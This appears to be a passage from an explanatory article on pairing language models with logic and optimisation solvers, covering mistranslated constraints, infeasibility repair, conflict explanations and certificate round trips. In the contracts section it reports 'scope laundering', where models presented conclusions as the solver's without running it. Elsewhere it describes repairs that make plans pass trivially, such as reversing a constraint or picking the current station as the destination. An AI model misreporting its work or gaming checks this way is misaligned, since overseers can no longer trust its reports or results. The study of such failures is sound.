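When a request is impossible, Z3 returns an unsatisfiable core, which is a set of conflicting constraints. It resembles an irreducible infeasible subset (IIS) but may include constraints that aren't needed for the conflict. The language model reads the core, looks up further information and suggests a change. In one example, the core identified an invalid first flight. The language model found no flights from St. Petersburg to Rockford, searched for destinations that did have flights, and proposed one. The user can accept, refuse or state a preference, and the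 process repeats until a plan exists or time runs out.

Hao and colleagues tested these repairs on 39 impossible requests for international Christmas trips and 12 TravelPlanner requests that they had made impossible. Averaged over several patterns of user response, the system repaired 81.6% of the requests in one set and 91.7% in the other. The test was hard because 27 of the 39 Christmas requests failed for more than one reason. But a repair counted as successful if it led to any plan, even one that didn't give travellers what they wanted, such as a flight to another city for someone visiting a sister in Rockford.

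Language models have also improved at writing travel plans themselves. Hao and colleagues cite a system that used outside critics to check a language model's plans and reached 65% on TravelPlanner with o1-preview. Yuan and colleagues report a result 6.67% above earlier leading methods on the same benchmark.

### A valid certificate for the wrong problem

Suppose the manager's email mentions the eight-hour shift only in passing, and the language model leaves it out. The solver then maximizes 5x + 4y subject to the battery limit alone. The best plan is six collections, worth 24. Valuing each battery unit at 2 proves this, because a delivery then uses battery worth 6, more than the delivery itself, and a collection uses battery worth exactly 4, the same as the collection. No plan can therefore be worth more than 12 × 2 = 24. The duality gap is zero and any checker would accept the certificate,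 even though six collections take 12 hours, four more than the shift allows.

The bound of 24 still holds for the real problem, though it is loose, because dropping a limit produces a relaxation. Adding a limit has the opposite effect. Suppose the language model adds a requirement that the robot keep one battery unit in reserve, which sounds sensible but isn't in the email. The best whole-number plan is then three deliveries and one collection, worth 19. The solver can prove this plan optimal, and the robot can carry it out safely, but the real optimum is 22. The solver would also report that two deliveries and three collections are impossible.

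| Error in translating the request | Does the plan obey the real limits? | Does the upper bound still hold? | Does a proof that no plan exists still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a limit | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
| Adds a limit | Yes | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |
| Gives an errand the wrong value | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |

An auditor should therefore look for missing limits to check whether a plan is safe, and for extra limits and wrong values to check whether a better plan exists.

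### Errors in formalizing contracts

Legal text is a hard test of such translations. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) gave five language models clauses from real non-disclosure agreements, each paired with a statement. The task was to decide whether the statement follows from the clause, contradicts it, or does neither. A language model translated both into logic, and the solver Z3 tested whether the clause could hold while the statement was false. If it couldn't, the statement followed. The researchers also asked the same model to classify the statement by running the solver on its translation.

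Some translations contained assumptions that were not in the contract. For example, one clause required either party to return materials on request, and the statement to be checked against it was that the recipient could keep some confidential information even after returning the rest. The translation added permissions, return obligations and clauses that survive the end of the agreement. Like the invented battery reserve, these additions can make the solver prove things that don't follow from the original text.

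Other errors arose after the translation. In 0.7% to 4.4% of cases, depending on the language model, Z3 reached the correct conclusion from the logic but the language model did not, because it overlooked a constraint that the logic implied. More often, the language model presented a conclusion as the solver's without having run the code, which Wang and colleagues call "scope laundering". They found it in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6% for Qwen excluding invalid inputs. They detected it by running Z3 themselves and finding cases where it returned "neither" but the language model had reported a definite result. This method would miss cases where the language model guessed Z3's answer correctly.

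The table compares the accuracy of the two methods. Always answering "neither" would have scored 48%.

| Language model | Accuracy of its own answer | Accuracy when Z3 ran | Unusable code after three rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
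| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Every language model did better with its own answer than with Z3's, partly because it could ignore flaws in its own translation. That helps someone who only wants the right answer, but it gives an auditor a conclusion that no proof supports. These rates will soon be out of date as language models improve. Engineers can prevent scope laundering by having ordinary software run the solver and record the output, as Hao and colleagues do.

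Better language models won't resolve every disagreement about the translation. Two human annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels. When the researchers relabelled 400 examples under strict logic, 89 moved to "neither", many because the original label relied on an unstated assumption. For example, one clause allows a recipient to use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. This limits the recipient to purposes stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Wang and colleagues suggest finding the smallest set of assumptions that would change the solver's verdict and asking a lawyer whether to accept them. The ward manager could answer a question about a battery reserve in the same way.

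### Modelling errors and impossible requests

When a solver finds that no plan exists, the request may be impossible or the language model may have mistranslated it. In *ORPilot*, Xie (2026) tries to prevent mistranslation by having a language model interview the user. It asks at most one question at a time, then summarizes the objective, decisions and constraints for the user to correct. In one test, a supply-chain problem with 9.7 million variables, the language model wrongly assumed that production costs and storage limits changed from month to month and that the warehouses started with stock. The user corrected these assumptions before any modelling began.

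If the solver still finds no feasible plan, ORPilot sends that result and the code back to the language model and asks for a revision, up to a set number of times. This works well for coding mistakes, but it is risky when the request is impossible, because then only changing the problem can produce a plan. If the wards want at least three deliveries and three collections, the language model could get a plan by changing "at least" to "at most" in the code.

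The auditor can tell the two cases apart more directly by asking the user about each member of the conflict. If the manager confirms the battery limit and both demands, the request is impossible, whatever mistakes the rest of the translation contains, because no further limit could make it possible. If one member is a battery reserve that the manager never asked for, the language model made a mistake.

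OptiChat, a 2025 system, starts from an existing optimization model. As Li and colleagues describe it, a language model explains the IIS, asks the user which figures can change, and uses a solver to find the smallest change that restores feasibility. In Li and colleagues' own vehicle-routing system, a language model writes a program that calculates which limits would have to change to permit each compromise route. On 100 test cases, language models wrote correct programs more often when they only had to relax each broken limit than when they had to use a more elaborate form of inverse optimization.

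Li and colleagues compared the systems on 50 kinds of infeasible routing problem, but they gave every system correct code, so the comparison doesn't test the translation of requests. They also scored each system on how well it balanced route cost against broken limits, which favours their system over OptiChat, because OptiChat looks only for the smallest repair. Their system's search is heuristic, so its failure to find a permitted route would not prove that none exists.

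Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff (2026), in *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning*, tested repairs on a laboratory production line. A language model reads the conflict the solver reports and proposes a change, which a person must approve. One request contained two independent conflicts. It specified a depth of 2 mm, when the drilling module accepted only 5 to 10 mm, and a destination that the conveyor could not reach. When the system repaired this request step by step, the solver reported the second conflict only after the first was repaired.

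In two of five runs on this request, the language model proposed changing the destination to the station where the product already was. This removed the conflict, and the planner dropped the transport step, producing a plan that was formally correct but did not move the product. This repair would meet both of the study's criteria for adaptive planning, which were that the system applied the change and that the solver then found a plan. The person approving such a change has to notice that it defeats the purpose of the request.

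### Turning a conflict into prose

LLMxMIP, the 2026 system by Lera-Leri and colleagues, uses GPT-4o to explain a genuine conflict once a solver has found it. The prompt contains the problem description, the plan, the user's question and the graph of reasons from X-MILP, written as a list of reasons and the connections between them. For comparison, the researchers used a prompt with the same reasons but no connections.

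The tests covered 65 pairs of explanations for degree plans and 65 pairs for project schedules. The degree plans used 82 subjects from a real degree at Western Sydney University. Completeness is the share of the reasons in the IIS that an explanation mentions. Reading level estimates how many years of education a reader needs to understand the explanation.

| Problem and prompt | Completeness | Words | Reading level |
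|---|---|---|---|
| Degree plans, with connections | 84% | 82 | 20.8 |
| Degree plans, without connections | 64% | 62 | 20.9 |
| Project schedules, with connections | 85% | 107 | 15.6 |
| Project schedules, without connections | 69% | 85 | 16.5 |

The connections made little difference with fewer than five reasons and helped most with five to ten. When a student asked why Programming Fundamentals was not in semester 4, the explanation with connections covered all eight rules in the conflict, while the one without them covered three and added vaguely that university rules "may restrict when certain subjects can be taken".

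Completeness matters more here than in an ordinary summary, because if an explanation leaves out one member of an IIS, the remaining rules can all be satisfied together. An average of 84% means that some explanations still left out a member. Readers can often fill in an obvious rule, such as that a student takes each subject only once, but they can't guess that a subject is unavailable in autumn.

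Lera-Leri and colleagues also claim that the graph reduces errors, but they report results only for completeness, length and readability. Their example of an error concerns a different question, which asks why Programming Fundamentals is not in semester 3. The course could be taken then, with Programming Techniques in semester 4 and Operating Systems Programming in semester 5, and the plan would be just as good. When GPT-4o received only the plan and the data, it wrongly replied that this change would violate the timing of prerequisites. The researchers attribute this error to language models' tendency to accept the assumption in a question.

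LLMxMIP avoids this error because the solver finds no conflict, so the system reports that the student's alternative is equally good. The graph plays no role here, since there is no graph without a conflict. The comparison of prompts excluded such questions, so it does not show whether the graph prevents errors of this kind. The researchers plan a study with students to test whether the explanations are useful.

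### Rebuilding the certificate from the text

An auditor could test an explanation by trying to recover the certificate from it. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, built a system that does this. One small neural network translates a certificate into English, copying the names of states directly from it. Another reconstructs the certificate from the English alone. A program then compares the reconstruction with the original.

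The certificates concern financial compliance procedures. For example, some give a path through the steps of a procedure, while others give a set of states that the procedure can never leave. An explanation counts as sound if the certificate reconstructed from it contains no fact that is absent from the original. The researchers tested the system on 420 certificates. They also tried 16 pairings of four prompted language models, in which one model wrote the explanation and a separate instance reconstructed the certificate.

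| Method | Sound explanations |
|---|---|
| Trained networks, best single decoding method | 61.7% |
| Trained networks, best decoding method for each certificate type | 78.6% |
| Trained networks, choosing among up to 37 attempts | 90.0% |
| The same, with sentence patterns left out of training | 82.4% |
| Best pair of prompted language models | 76.1% |

The main comparison, 90.0% against 76.1%, gives the trained networks many more attempts. They can produce 37 candidates in 0.185 seconds and keep the one whose reconstruction recovers most of the original, while each pair of language models had only one attempt. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this and estimate that 37 language-model attempts would take about 370 seconds, so the comparison reflects what is practical at scale more than which method explains better. The final score also comes from the same reconstruction network that helped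 choose the candidates, which favours text that this network can reconstruct from accurately.

A sound explanation in this sense can still be false. For example, the impossible request for three deliveries and three collections might be explained as "The robot can't make three deliveries because its battery holds only 12 units." The reconstruction would contain the battery limit and the delivery demand, which both appear in the original conflict, so the explanation counts as sound. But it is false, because three deliveries need only 9 units. It omits the collection demand, so it would score two facts out of three on the researchers' separate measure of coverage.

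For an IIS, the auditor can run a stricter test by sending the reconstructed constraints to a solver and checking that they still conflict. If the explanation omits any member of the IIS, the remaining constraints can all hold at once and the test fails.

The round trip can also fail when the explanation is good. The reconstruction network made a factual error in 3.6% of cases when given reference explanations. The opposite risk is that the two networks develop a private language. To test for this, the researchers altered the explanations before reconstruction. In the version that had scored 61.7%, shuffling the words cut the score to 6.2%, and swapping two state names cut it to 17.1%. The researchers conclude that there is no private language.

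The test shows that the reconstruction depends on the words and their order, but not that the words have their usual meanings. If one network always wrote "cycle" for the path leading into a cycle, and the other had learned to reverse the mistake, the pair would still reconstruct the certificate, and shuffling the words would still make the reconstruction fail. Training on explanations from human-written templates makes this unlikely. Among the prompted language models, two copies of the same model generally did better than two different models, which Rodriguez and colleagues attribute to conventions that other models don't share. An independent reader, ideally a person, is therefore a better test than the system's own partner.

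A round trip that starts from the certificate also can't detect an error in the request's translation. An explanation of the plan with six collections could reproduce the battery limit, the price of 2 and the bound of 24 perfectly, even though the robot would still need 12 hours. Wang and colleagues cite work that applies a round trip to the formalization, checking whether the logic keeps its meaning when translated back into ordinary language. This can detect a translation that has drifted, but not show which unstated assumptions the user would accept.

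### Contradictions across a model's answers

An auditor can also look for conflicts among a language model's own statements. Suppose the robot's planner is a language model, and in separate conversations it makes three claims about normal days with 12 battery units:

- It always keeps at least one battery unit in reserve.
- It always makes at least two deliveries.
- It always makes at least three collections.

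Any two of these claims can be true together, so comparing them in pairs would not reveal a conflict. But all three can't be true, because two deliveries and three collections need 12 units and the reserve leaves only 11. Adding the three constraints with multipliers of 1, 3 and 2 gives 0 ≤ −1, so they form an IIS. Finding this conflict is useful if the hospital treats the claims as promises, because no planner, however it works, could keep all three.

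The conflict alone does not show which claim is false, but the robot's usual plan, with three deliveries and one collection, violates the third, so that claim is false. The auditor also had to translate the answers into constraints, and may have taken "always" literally when it meant "usually". Since language models tend to accept the assumptions in a question, three differently worded questions might produce a contradiction that has nothing to do with how the model plans.

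Consistent answers are also weak evidence. A planner that repeats its usual schedule could claim to keep one battery unit in reserve, and its plans would match the claim until the battery changed. In the scope laundering that Wang and colleagues observed, language models misreported how they had reached an answer, which is a reason not to take such accounts on trust. Current verification tools also cannot prove that a claim is true of a network as large as a language model.
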